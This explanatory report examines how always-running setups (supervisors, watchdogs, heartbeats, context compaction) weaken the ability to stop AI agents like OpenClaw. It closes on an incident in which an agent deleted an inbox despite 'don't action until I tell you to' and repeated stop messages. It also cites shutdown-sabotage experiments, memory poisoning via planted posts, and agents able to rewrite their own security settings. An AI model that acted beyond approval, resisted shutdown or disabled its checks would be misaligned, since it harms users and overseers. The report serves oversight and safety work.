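# How users' wish for always-running AI agents weakens the off-switch

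## What it takes to stop an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it use tools, accounts and files over many steps. A chatbot waits for the user after each answer, while an agent keeps working in a loop until it has finished the task or needs something from a person. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* breaks this loop down into planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. Software developers use agents to write and test code, and other people use them to file expenses or deal with email.

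Many users want their agent to keep working while they sleep and to resume after a crash or a restart of the computer. This property, called persistence, is useful, but it can make the agent harder to stop. If a laptop is set never to sleep, for example, closing the lid no longer halts the agent, and other measures people take to keep the agent running have similar effects. How much this matters depends on which other ways of stopping the agent remain, and that depends on what the agent consists of.

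### The parts of a running agent

Suppose someone has an agent that sorts email overnight. At two in the morning it files the newsletters, answers the easy questions and archives the rest.

The language model behind an AI agent takes in text and returns text, usually on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. If it returns a request to archive an email, the email stays where it is until a program, which engineers often call a harness, carries out the request. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats this distinction between requesting an action and carrying it out as central to the question of who can halt an agent. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines a harness as the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools, maintains state, resumes work and has effects outside itself.

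The program needs a machine, which may be the owner's laptop, a small computer left on in a cupboard or a rented server. It also needs something to start the work at two o'clock. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, uses a timer called a heartbeat. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of a social network for such agents, the timer fires every thirty minutes by default and sets off a checklist of recurring tasks. The agent also needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let it use a model, an account or a service. A token is a string of characters that a service issues to a program so that the program doesn't have to hold the password. The email agent has at least two credentials, one to open the mailbox and one to call the model, usually at the owner's expense.

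An interruption is any event that halts the agent's work, whether intended, like a stop command, or unintended, like a flat battery. An off-switch is any means by which a person can halt the agent in practice, from sending a chat message to pulling the plug. The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for high-risk systems, but an agent has no single place to put such a button. Perez counts at least six sites where someone could halt a running agent, including the model, the connections to outside services and the power supply, and finds that a halt at any one of them leaves something running or unfinished elsewhere.

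Stops also differ in how long they last. After a durable stop, the agent stays off until a person deliberately starts it again. Many ordinary stop commands aren't durable. On a Mac, the default stop command lasts only for the current boot session, according to OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service*. Users have to add a separate option to make the stop last through a reboot.

### What each stop does to the email agent

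Say the owner wakes at half past two and finds the agent archiving messages that need an answer.

The obvious way to stop an agent is to type "stop" into the chat. If the program recognises the word as a command, it can end the agent's loop itself. If it passes the word to the model as ordinary text, whether the agent stops depends on how the model responds. Perez describes an instruction, however firm, as just another consideration for the model to weigh. Even a command that the program handles may take a while. When a user requests and approves a stop in OpenClaw's chat, the reply confirms only that the program has scheduled the stop. The program then lets current work finish and cancels whatever remains after a grace period. An agent scheduled to run every night will also start again the following night unless the message changed its schedule.

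Ending the process, by quitting the program or forcing it to close, is more certain. The model can no longer do anything to the mailbox, because no program is running to carry out its requests. A request already sent to the mail service may still take effect. The program's files, schedule and credentials remain, so whatever started the program before can start it again.

Removing the schedule prevents tomorrow's run but doesn't stop tonight's, which began at two and will continue until the inbox is empty. People who think of the schedule as the agent may well remove it and leave the current run going.

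Revoking an agent's credentials for a mailbox shuts it out of the mailbox but leaves the program running. According to Google's *How authorized access works*, an application whose token the user has revoked cannot reach that user's information until the user authorises it again. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* describes much the same effect when a user changes their password, as mail applications stop syncing until the user signs in again. Either step comes close to a durable stop for the mailbox, but the agent keeps any other access it has, such as to the owner's calendar or to commands on the machine. Perez notes that a program cut off from one tool may retry, substitute another or find a different route to the same end. Revoking the key to the model is broader, because the program then has no model to decide its next step, unless it holds a key to a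 second one.

The provider can also refuse to serve the model. This kind of stop is broad and quick, but the owner does not control it. The provider may refuse because the owner has reached a usage limit, or for reasons unrelated to the owner. On June 12, 2026, as Perez recounts, Anthropic withdrew its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from every customer, because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using them and the company could not separate its users by nationality. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Until then, an email agent that relied on it would have stopped sorting email, but its program would have kept running and any instructions it had already issued would still have been on their way.

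None of these measures returns the archived messages to the inbox or recalls a reply the agent has sent. Perez calls such effects the blind spot of stopping. They make speed important, because an agent that handles a message every few seconds can get through many more messages in the ten minutes it takes to find the right setting.

### Three ways a stop fails

The most studied failure is an agent ignoring the stop. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests for it by inserting a shutdown request at a chosen point in the record of a task and checking whether the agent complies. In other experiments, which Perez reviews, models sabotaged the mechanism meant to shut them down. Perez also notes that the scenarios are stylised, that the models often suspect a test, and that nobody has figures for how common the behaviour is in ordinary use.

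An agent can also ignore an instruction to stop without resisting it in any real sense. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026), a guide for software engineers, describes how a program condenses earlier text over a long run, so that each summary preserves the original goal less accurately. An instruction to halt, or to ask before deleting anything, could presumably fade in the same way.

Other stops never reach the part that is doing the work. Large tasks often involve an orchestrator, an agent that hands pieces of the job to sub-agents, and the sub-agents may stay active after someone has stopped the orchestrator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that the orchestrator pass a shutdown on to its sub-agents and that each sub-agent shut down automatically after a time limit. Removing an agent's access to an account can also be incomplete. Composio (2026), a company whose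 service connects agents to outside accounts, warns in its documentation that deleting a connected account there does not revoke the token at the outside service, where it may stay live until it expires. An agent that reached the account only through Composio still loses access, but one whose program kept a copy of the token may keep it. On a Mac, according to OpenClaw's *Restart and supervision*, the program rejects the command-line stop when it comes from inside its own process, as happens when the agent runs the command for its owner, and shows an instruction to run it from an outside terminal.

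In the remaining kind of failure, the stop works but something then restarts the agent. The usual cause is a supervisor, which is operating-system software that starts a program and restarts it when it exits, such as launchd on Macs or systemd on most Linux machines. A watchdog, which is a separate program that checks at intervals whether the agent is running and starts it if it is not, can also restart it. OpenClaw's troubleshooting advice includes a watchdog script for Macs on which the supervisor has stopped restarting the program after a burst of crashes. An agent that runs on a schedule will also start again at its next scheduled time.

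None of this requires the agent to resist. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a paper on a model that runs on the user's own device, reproduces a set of standing instructions for OpenClaw that includes the sentence "Do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking." An agent could follow that instruction fully, accept the stop at once, and still be running again seconds later because a supervisor restarted the process. Training a model to accept shutdown would not help here, since the model plays no part in the restart. The remedy is to change the machine's settings, which the owner or the maker of the program can do. Ending the process works well against an agent that ignores messages, provided nothing restarts it.

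A supervisor can treat a crash and a stop command differently. On Linux, systemd is set to always restart OpenClaw, but explicitly stopping the program suspends that rule until someone starts it again. The agent can still return at the next login or boot. A simple watchdog that checks only whether the program is running cannot distinguish a crash from a stop command.

### Why people want agents that keep running

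One argument for persistence is that agents can do larger tasks when they run for longer. Osmani writes that an agent can fix a small bug or summarise a document in ten minutes, while in ten hours it can build a whole feature of a program or do overnight research that used to take a junior analyst. Interrupting a long run can waste hours of work. Osmani gives the example of an agent that works through 200 documents in four hours and hits an error on the next one. If it has not saved its progress, it has to start again from the beginning. Osmani also lists inbox triage as suitable work for an agent that waits for events and acts on them as they arrive, and such an agent is of little use if it isn't running when they do.

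Much of the engineering therefore goes into keeping interruptions from ending an agent's work. Programs save their state to disk so that a new copy can take over when the old one stops. Companies offer to run the agent on their own servers, where, according to Osmani, an eight-hour job can continue after the user closes their laptop.

Closing the laptop lid used to stop the agent, though, and so did a crash. Sleep, crashes and usage limits have all served as accidental off-switches. They do it badly, because their timing has nothing to do with whether the agent is doing harm, and they can leave a job half done. Users have good reason to want rid of them, but they did limit how long a mistake could go unnoticed. An email agent that had misunderstood its instructions could work through messages only until the laptop went to sleep. Osmani warns that without a hard cap on spending, an agent can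 burn through a week's budget in an afternoon. A usage limit that annoys the owner on most days also caps that loss.

Some people remove a stop on purpose. An owner whose flatmate keeps closing the program might set it to restart after every exit so that the flatmate can't stop it. More often, probably, the loss is a side effect. An owner turns off sleep so that the agent can sort the email by breakfast, without considering that closing the laptop's lid will no longer stop it. The resulting machines may be hard to tell apart, but the two owners need different kinds of stop. The second owner never meant to lose the ability to stop the agent and would presumably accept a replacement, such as a phone button that keeps the agent stopped until morning. The first would look for a way around that button, so any stop meant to bind that owner has to be somewhere the owner does not control.

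### Four questions for every case

Whether a persistent agent can still be stopped depends on which stops still work, who can use them, how fast they act and how long they hold. Perez asks nearly the same questions about the technical side of stopping (what can be stopped, where, by whom and how quickly) and also considers the harm that the stop itself may cause. This report treats duration as a separate question because a persistent agent is designed to come back after an interruption.

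If only the owner can stop an agent, nobody else can stop it while the owner is on a plane. But letting anybody stop it invites abuse. Perez reports a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's.

If the email agent's owner is away from home with only a phone, they can try sending it a chat message. This may work within seconds if the program reads new messages while it is busy, but the agent stays stopped only until its next scheduled run. Revoking the mailbox token takes a few minutes in a browser and keeps the agent out of the mailbox until the owner signs in again. The owner can end the process only if they have set up remote access. A partner at home could unplug the computer, which is as fast as any other method, but could not revoke the token without the owner's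 password. The people receiving the agent's mistaken replies can do none of this. If the owner moves the agent to a rented server under a supervisor so that power cuts at home no longer interrupt it, the partner can no longer stop it by unplugging the computer. Even if the owner gets remote access and kills the process, the supervisor may restart it almost immediately.

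## OpenClaw on an always-on Mac mini

OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, became popular in early 2026. Users talk to it through ordinary messaging apps, and some have bought a small desktop computer, such as Apple's Mac mini, just to keep it running. Whether OpenClaw stays off after being stopped depends mostly on how the owner has set up that computer.

### What runs on the owner's computer

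OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a program that runs continuously and connects the language model to everything else. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) traces a message through the code as it stood in February 2026. When someone writes to the agent on WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or iMessage, the gateway gathers the chat history, the available tools and any relevant instructions, and sends them to the model. It then runs the tools the model requests until the task finishes or fails, and sends the answer back to the chat.

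The tools include shell commands and a web browser. OpenClaw typically runs with its owner's privileges, and by default its main session runs outside any sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can access). Eykholt and colleagues conclude that the agent can modify its own configuration and code, and that an attacker who hides instructions in a file or web page could in theory use this to switch off the agent's security features. The settings that start the gateway at login and restart it after a crash usually belong to the same user account, so an agent could change those too, either on an attacker's instructions or because its owner asked it to make sure it never goes down.

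The gateway also works when nobody has written to it, prompted by scheduled jobs, signals from other online services or the half-hourly heartbeat. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* that each heartbeat is a full turn of the agent, in which the model can use tools as if the owner had asked it to. By default none of this appears in the chat. If the model finds nothing that needs the owner's attention, it returns a fixed code and the gateway drops the reply. An owner looking at a quiet chat can't tell whether the agent is idle or busy, and is unlikely to stop work they don't know about.

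### Why people give it its own computer

The computer has little to do, because the model usually runs on the provider's servers. In *Your OpenClaw Agent Doesn't Sleep. Your Laptop Does*, Hall, Michels and Sekar, who work for the hosting company Akamai, recommend the smallest server it rents out. Akamai stands to gain from this advice, but they describe a familiar problem with running long jobs on a laptop. Sleep mode, dropped Wi-Fi and the owner's own use of the machine can all disrupt the agent.

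A Mac mini has no lid to close or battery to run down, and unlike a rented Linux server, it can connect the agent to iMessage. Using a separate machine also limits what an agent with its owner's privileges can reach, provided the owner doesn't sign the machine in to all their accounts. But the owner is less likely to notice the agent doing something odd on a computer in a cupboard, possibly without a screen, than on the laptop in front of them.

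Apple has acknowledged the demand without putting a number on it. On the company's earnings call of April 30, 2026, Tim Cook, then chief executive, called the Mac mini and the larger Mac Studio "amazing platforms for AI and agentic tools" (transcript in Six Colors, 2026). He said that customers had recognised this faster than Apple predicted and that supply of the two models might take several months to catch up. Cook didn't name OpenClaw in that answer, but according to TidBITS's *iPhone and Services Drive Apple to Record Q2 2026 Despite Supply Constraints*, the remark was partly an acknowledgment that people were buying Mac minis to run OpenClaw agents. TidBITS guessed that people wanted the Mac Studio to run language models locally.

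Overall Mac sales are a poor measure of how many agents are running. On the July call, Cook again mentioned customers using the Mac mini for agents, according to Snell's transcript, *One last time, this is Tim* (2026). Mac revenue had grown 29% in a year, but Apple credited the MacBook Pro and the new MacBook Neo, both laptops. In November, Apple reported a record year for Mac unit sales and named the same two laptops as the main drivers, according to Six Colors' *He admit it!* (2026). The Mac mini shortage is also an imperfect measure, because Apple was short of advanced chips too.

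No reliable public count of OpenClaw installations seems to exist. The closest figure comes from Moltbook, a social network for such agents. Zhang and colleagues report that Moltbook claimed more than 1.5 million registered agents within weeks of its launch in January 2026, but this is a count of accounts, and one owner can register several. Many installations also run on laptops or Linux servers. It seems safe to conclude that people bought enough Mac minis for running agents to affect Apple's supply, but it isn't clear how many of those machines run OpenClaw or how many run it day and night.

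### The layers that keep it running

The simplest way to keep an agent running is to turn off sleep. OpenClaw's *Gateway service and process* advises people who use a Mac mini as an always-on server to turn off system sleep, disk sleep, standby and Power Nap, a feature that lets a sleeping Mac wake briefly for background work. Wi-Fi can drop out momentarily during these wakes, and in releases before 2026.5.26, trying to connect during a dropout could crash the gateway. Changing the settings makes these dropouts much rarer but doesn't eliminate them. It also means that sleep no longer pauses the agent.

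The next layer starts the gateway automatically. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway on macOS*, a fresh installation of the Mac app doesn't do this by default, and the gateway runs only while the app is open. If the owner turns on "Keep OpenClaw running when the app is closed" or installs the background service from the command line, launchd, the Mac's supervisor, runs the gateway and starts it when the owner logs in. Linux servers use systemd for this, and Hall and colleagues tell readers to install the service during setup so that the agent keeps running if the terminal disconnects and comes back after a reboot.

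Without the background service, the Mac app restarts a crashed gateway itself. It retries after one, two, four and eight seconds, then stops and shows the error after a fifth rapid failure. With the service, launchd handles restarts less predictably. After a burst of crashes, it can stop restarting the gateway for about an hour under a protective rule that Apple doesn't document, and start again when the owner logs in or opens OpenClaw's dashboard. The agent's messaging channels go silent in the meantime, but the status page usually looks normal because the gateway is running again by the time the owner checks it.

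This quirk could also mislead an owner who wants the agent off. Someone who kills the gateway several times in a row may trigger the protective rule and conclude that the gateway has stopped for good. Opening the dashboard to check could then restart it.

To shorten these silent outages, OpenClaw suggests adding a watchdog that checks the gateway every five minutes. The setup also includes heartbeats and scheduled jobs, which regularly give the gateway work. Without them, keeping it running all the time would be of little use.

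Witcheer Almanac's *24/7 Hermes Agent on a Mac Mini* (2026) explains why all this seems worth the trouble to one owner, who runs Hermes around the clock. Hermes is a separate agent with a gateway similar to OpenClaw's. One job reads the new notes in a folder at 7:30 each morning and sends a five-line briefing over Telegram. If the gateway dies, the owner writes, "your jobs stop and nothing tells you." The owner had found that the ordinary start command could silently remove the gateway from launchd's control and leave it running unsupervised, with no sign of trouble until the first crash or reboot.

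Both this account and OpenClaw's troubleshooting advice are as much about the agent going silent as about lost work. An alert on the owner's phone when the gateway goes down would deal with the silence and let a person decide whether to restart it. But that person may be asleep, and the briefing would be late. For a job that only reads notes and writes a summary, an automatic restart has little downside and saves the owner from getting up. Automatic restarts are harder to justify for an agent that can delete or send things, because a crash might be the first sign that something has gone wrong.

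### What happens after each kind of stop

Suppose the owner has turned on the background service and now wants to turn the agent off. The table below draws on OpenClaw's documentation and assumes the owner hasn't added a watchdog.

| What the owner does | On a Mac, under launchd | On Linux, under systemd |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a stop in the gateway's chat and approves it | The reply confirms that a stop is scheduled. The gateway then winds down. It returns after the next reboot. | The reply is the same. The gateway returns at the next login or boot. |
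| Quits the Mac app | The gateway keeps running. | There is no Mac app to quit. Closing a remote terminal leaves the gateway running. |
| Ends the process | launchd starts it again. | systemd starts it again. |
| Runs the official stop command | The gateway stays off for the current boot session and returns after the next reboot. | The gateway stays off until the next login or boot. |
| Reboots the machine | The gateway returns when the owner logs in. | The gateway returns at login or boot. |
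| Uses the stop that persists | With the "disable" option, the gateway stays off through reboots until someone explicitly starts it. | After a stop and a "mask", the gateway stays off through reboots, and even an explicit start fails until someone removes the mask. |

Quitting the app and rebooting the computer do the least to stop the agent, though they are among the most natural things to try. Quitting works on a fresh installation, where the gateway runs as part of the app, but not once the owner has chosen the always-on setting. The setting's label describes what it does, but someone who turned it on months ago or inherited the machine from a colleague may not realize it is on.

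Ending the process only triggers a restart. The official stop command avoids this by going through the supervisor. On a Mac, it waits until launchd has removed the gateway from its list of services, the processes have exited and the gateway has released its network port. The stop command also works when OpenClaw's configuration is broken, while the start command requires a valid one. This difference is sensible because an owner may particularly want to stop a misconfigured agent.

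The chat command is the easiest way to stop the gateway from a phone, but it is also the hardest to confirm. OpenClaw doesn't guarantee that even the reply saying the stop is scheduled will arrive before the connection closes. If the preparations for stopping fail, the gateway returns an error and keeps running. On Linux, if systemd definitively rejects the stop after the gateway has wound down its work, the program starts a new gateway in the same process. An owner who sees nothing on the phone after "Scheduled Gateway stop" can't tell whether the stop worked, and OpenClaw advises checking the status from a separate terminal. A plain "stop" may end only the current task, in which case the next heartbeat will still run.

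By design, the default stop lasts only until the next reboot. On a Mac, it leaves automatic recovery in place for future crashes, and a later start command works without extra steps. This suits an owner who stops the gateway for maintenance and wants it to come back, but it is much less suitable for one who has lost confidence in the agent. That owner might run the stop command on Friday, see that it worked, and have the agent running again on Monday because the Mac installed an update over the weekend and restarted.

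Macs and Linux offer different longer-lasting stops. The "disable" option exists only on Macs. On Linux, the owner can mask the service, which makes systemd reject every attempt to start it. OpenClaw never removes a mask automatically, and its updater won't proceed while the mask is in place. The mask is the firmer of the two because a start command, whether from a script or another person, can't reverse it. The Mac app also has an "OpenClaw Active" switch that enables or disables the background service, and an app update leaves a paused gateway paused. For owners who never open a terminal, that switch is probably the closest thing to a durable stop.

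A computer can also run more than one gateway. OpenClaw's troubleshooting advice covers machines where an old or parallel installation runs alongside the current one. The stop command acts on the service it has on record, so if the agent still answers after a successful stop, the owner may be talking to the other installation. A deeper version of the status command searches for these extra services.

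### Whether a watchdog undoes a stop

A watchdog that restarts anything it finds missing would make the results in the table much worse. The watchdog OpenClaw suggests probably doesn't do this, because of how it performs the restart.

Every five minutes, the watchdog looks up the gateway in launchd's list of services and, if the gateway isn't running, tells launchd to start it. That command works only for services on the list. A crashed gateway stays on the list, so the watchdog restarts it. The official stop command removes the gateway from the list, so the watchdog's attempts should fail until somebody starts the gateway again or the Mac reboots. OpenClaw doesn't guarantee this behaviour, but it follows from how the two commands work.

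The home-made watchdog in Witcheer Almanac also runs every five minutes, but it searches for the gateway's process. If it finds none, it clears any leftover registration and registers the service again from the file on disk. An ordinary stop leaves that file in place, so the watchdog would bring the agent back within five minutes of a deliberate stop. If launchd returns an error, the watchdog starts the program in the background without launchd. Disabling the service can cause such an error, so the watchdog might undo even a stop that the owner meant to last.

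The setup instructions include two tests. In the first, the owner kills the gateway, waits five minutes and confirms that the watchdog has restarted it. In the second, the owner reboots the Mac and confirms that the gateway is back within five minutes "without logging in." A service that starts at login stays off after a reboot until someone enters a password, so a reboot can stop it by accident. This watchdog avoids that because it runs from cron, a scheduler that starts with the computer.

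To turn such an agent off, the owner has to first remove the watchdog's entry from cron and then stop the gateway. The person who wrote the script can do this easily when nothing is urgent, but someone who copied it from a website six months earlier may not remember that it exists. A small change to the script would solve most of the problem. It could check for a file named something like "stay-off" and do nothing if it finds one. The agent would still restart automatically after a crash, but the owner could also stop it and have it stay off.

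Witcheer Almanac also limits the possible harm by not letting the agent publish anything. The agent queues drafts for the owner, who approves or rejects them over Telegram and publishes the approved ones by hand. For the shared folder of notes, the guide recommends a key that opens only that repository, so that someone who broke into the Mac couldn't use the key to reach the owner's other work. These limits hold even if nobody manages to stop the agent, and for a machine that runs unattended they may be more useful than a better stop command. They don't limit what the agent spends on the model, though, or prevent it from filling the folder with bad notes.

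OpenClaw warns against home-made launchd jobs that start, stop or restart the gateway, because they can create restart loops. Its status command lists unexpected jobs of this kind, and a repair command removes those it can verify as stray. Both commands are useful to an owner who can't work out why the agent keeps coming back. However, a watchdog run from cron probably wouldn't appear on the list, because it isn't a launchd job.

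### What continues after the gateway stops

Stopping the gateway doesn't always stop the agents. A related tool called NanoClaw Pro runs each agent in a container, a sealed-off environment with access only to chosen folders. A launchd service on the Mac receives messages and starts the containers. According to the tool's documentation, containers that are already running when the service stops continue until they finish or time out. The default time limit is thirty minutes, and up to five containers can run at once. An owner who stops the service because an agent is doing damage could therefore leave five agents working for up to half an hour, with the program that normally relays their messages switched off.

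The containers protect the rest of the Mac while they finish, and letting them finish avoids leaving files half written. To stop them sooner, the owner has to use the container software directly or start the service again, which kills containers left over from earlier runs. After restarting, the service picks up any messages it hadn't processed before the shutdown, so the request that caused the trouble might run again.

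OpenClaw's own stop reaches further, since it also ends the gateway's unfinished runs. But in newer versions, eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart, according to OpenClaw's release notes, *v2026.9.2*. This helps users whose jobs fail overnight. It also makes restarting the gateway a less reliable way to get rid of a task that has gone wrong, because the task may continue afterward.

An ordinary stop does not schedule this recovery, so OpenClaw does distinguish ending the work from restarting the gateway, but the owner has to know which command does which. The same release also makes intervention easier by letting users of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on supported connections, correct ongoing work without waiting for the model to finish its response. For many mistakes, the owner only wants a correction, which leaves the rest of the task intact.

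The agent's memory also survives a stop. OpenClaw keeps long-term notes in files, which the agent rereads when a new session begins. By default, heartbeats run in the same session as the owner's conversation, so what the agent reads during them can also enter these notes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by building a replica of Moltbook, planting false claims there and letting OpenClaw agents read them during heartbeats. They then asked the agents for help with software security, financial decisions and academic references. The false claims misled the agents in up to 61% of cases within the same session. When the agents saved notes in the ordinary way, up to 91% of the false material reached long-term memory, and it influenced behaviour in later sessions in up to 76% of cases.

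These are the highest rates across the conditions tested, on a version of OpenClaw from January 2026. A fix proposed the following month removes heartbeats from the session record if they found nothing to report, though the two kinds of work still share a session. If an owner stops the agent because it has begun to give strange advice, restarting it will not clear the cause, which stays in the memory files until someone reads them and deletes what doesn't belong there.

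### Stopping it from somewhere else

An owner who is away from the machine needs a remote login for most of the stops in the table, and security rules can block that login. The Akamai guide tells owners of rented servers to accept remote logins only from their own internet address, because the server holds the agent's keys and memory. This rule would lock out an owner staying at a hotel, who would have to use the hosting company's website to change the rule or switch the server off. Rebooting the server there would not keep the agent stopped, because Hall and colleagues have the reader install it so that it restarts with the server.

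If someone unplugs the Mac mini, an agent that depends on the ordinary background service should stay off until the power is back and the owner's account logs in. A watchdog that runs from cron would not wait for the login.

An owner could also set up a phone shortcut that logs in to the Mac and runs the stop command. OpenClaw requires an extra "force" option when the command comes from a script rather than a person at a terminal, so a shortcut without it would fail. The shortcut would also need the "disable" option for the stop to survive a reboot. Neither option is hard to add, but the owner should learn about them before the trip.

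## The inbox deletion that could not be stopped from a phone

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her email and suggest what to delete. The agent began deleting without her approval, and none of the messages she sent from her phone stopped it. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she helps make AI systems do what people intend. Her account spread widely.

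### What happened

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. For weeks it had worked well on what she called her "toy inbox". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, it was already archiving old email in some of her accounts when she pointed it at her personal inbox. She asked for suggestions on what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

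Yue later posted a screenshot of what followed, which the software developer Willison (2026) describes on his blog. The agent posted its commands to the chat as it ran them. One was meant to trash every email in the inbox from before February 15 that wasn't on a list to keep. Another included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She then had to "RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb", where she killed all the processes.

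The agent probably removed hundreds of emails from the inbox. That figure comes from the agent's own message to Yue afterwards, which appears in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, and it includes both trashed and archived emails. TechBriefly (2026) says more than 200 but gives no basis for the number. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* says the agent deleted the entire inbox, which the messages Yue shared don't support. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives no number and describes only an attempt to delete. Yue could probably have recovered most of the emails, because archiving only takes an email out of the inbox and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for thirty days.

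### How a summary can lose an instruction

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. For an agent, this text includes the user's messages, the agent's replies and whatever its tools return, such as the contents of emails. When a conversation approaches the limit, a program like OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary and keeps the most recent messages intact, a process called context compaction. The mid-February version of OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026) lists compaction as on by default.

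Compaction, which replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary, also keeps an agent running. Without it, a job that filled the context window would end in an error, which would be another accidental off-switch. But an instruction given at the start of a job is among the first text to be summarized. A summary written to help the agent finish will tend to keep the task and the progress, and may leave out a condition such as "ask me first".

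Yue believes her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction as a result. The toy inbox had presumably never filled the context window. If so, weeks of good results there were little evidence of how the agent would handle a large inbox.

Her explanation is plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on the incident, using Yue's own rule and an open-weight model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which authorised no deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the rule and in 28 of the 75 where it had not. When the researchers restated the rule just after compaction, the agent still deleted emails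 in 13 sessions.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models with rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while it could see the full conversation, but after compaction, models broke the rules in 30% of cases. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the rate may be lower in everyday use. Violations rose much more for arbitrary company rules than for rules such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, which models often follow without being told. Clearing out old email is an ordinary, helpful task, so little else would keep a model from doing it once the rule against it is gone.

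*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in real coding sessions, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as instructions about what to build.

Nobody has published the summary from Yue's session, so her explanation of the cause remains an inference. When she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence that the rule had survived, because her question restated it. Yue had also tried beforehand to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files. In a reply included in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out.

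OpenClaw has since changed how it summarises conversations. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the program now keeps a copy of the user's active request in the summary, up to a size limit, even after repeated compactions. Yue gave her rule in the same message as her request, so the change might well have preserved the rule. Older details can still drop out of the summary. The full conversation stays on disk, but it is no longer all in the model's input.

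### Why her messages didn't stop the agent

OpenClaw handles stop commands without involving the model. It compares each incoming message with a list of stop phrases. If the message matches, the gateway ends the current run, discards the messages queued behind it and stops any sub-agents the run started.

In February, OpenClaw's list of stop phrases contained only "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", according to *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a record of the later code change. The separate command "/stop" also worked. Capitalization didn't matter, but the phrase had to be the whole message, so "STOP OPENCLAW" failed.

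A message that didn't match went into a queue. According to OpenSoul's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from January, OpenClaw by default held new messages until the current run ended and then passed them to the model together. *OpenClaw Optimization*, a user's notes on configuring the program, describes the same problem on Discord, where a message sent while the agent was partway through eight tool calls waited until all eight had finished.

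If Yue was using the default setting, her orders were waiting behind the deletions she wanted to stop, so the model would not have read them yet and could hardly have defied them. That would make the incident quite different from experiments in which a model receives a shutdown request and works around it. Even if the model had seen her messages, they might not have worked. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) reports that some models rarely notice a halt notice in the middle of a task.

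A message saying only "stop" would probably have worked. PC Gamer (2026) reproduces a reply on X telling Yue this and advising her to repeat the word if several tasks were queued. The old code supports the first point. So someone could stop the agent from a phone, but only if they knew which words the program accepted.

### What the longer list of stop phrases fixes

OpenClaw's developers responded almost at once. Their first code change added the stop phrases "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", which match two of Yue's messages, but it still treated "do not do that" as ordinary conversation. According to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026), version 2026.2.24-beta.1 added that phrase too, along with stop phrases in nine other languages, including Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. It also accepts punctuation at the end of a stop phrase, so an exclamation mark no longer prevents a match.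 If Yue had been running this version, the message at 6:01 should have ended the run.

The phrase still has to be the whole message. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* doesn't list "stop deleting my emails" or "no, no, no". The current list also adds "halt" and drops "wait", so someone who learned the old list could send "wait" and fail to stop the agent. Under a looser rule, though, a message such as "stop the gym newsletter" could end an unrelated job.

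Messages that don't match now reach the model sooner. According to *Command queue*, OpenClaw by default passes them to the model during the run, at the next point where the model decides what to do. Tools that are already running finish first. This would help if the agent were deleting emails a few at a time, but a single command can loop through a whole inbox, and the message might then arrive after the emails were deleted. Commands running in the background need a separate instruction to end them, which OpenClaw tells users to send through the agent.

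Users who want a firmer response can choose the "interrupt" setting, under which any new message ends the current run. They no longer have to remember a phrase, but a stray "thanks" could cut off hours of useful work. That risk seems acceptable for an agent with permission to delete things.

No list of phrases helps if the message never reaches the gateway. If the home internet connection fails, an agent that depends on online email and a remote model can't do much either. It is worse if only the link to the messaging app breaks, because the agent can keep deleting while its owner can't reach it by chat.

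Even a successful stop ends only the current run, so the next heartbeat can start the agent again, as it can after a restart. The faulty summary also remains in the conversation. If Yue had stopped the agent and then told it to carry on with its suggestions, the model could have started deleting again, much as it did in the sessions Wang and colleagues ran. Starting a new conversation would clear the summary, but the user has to know to do that.

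### What the Mac mini contributed

The surest way to stop the agent was to shut it down on the computer running it, and using a Mac mini made that slower. If the agent had been running on a laptop in front of her, Yue could have closed the lid or killed the process within seconds. Instead, she spent about two minutes sending orders to stop and then had to get to the Mac mini, and the agent could keep working through the inbox the whole time.

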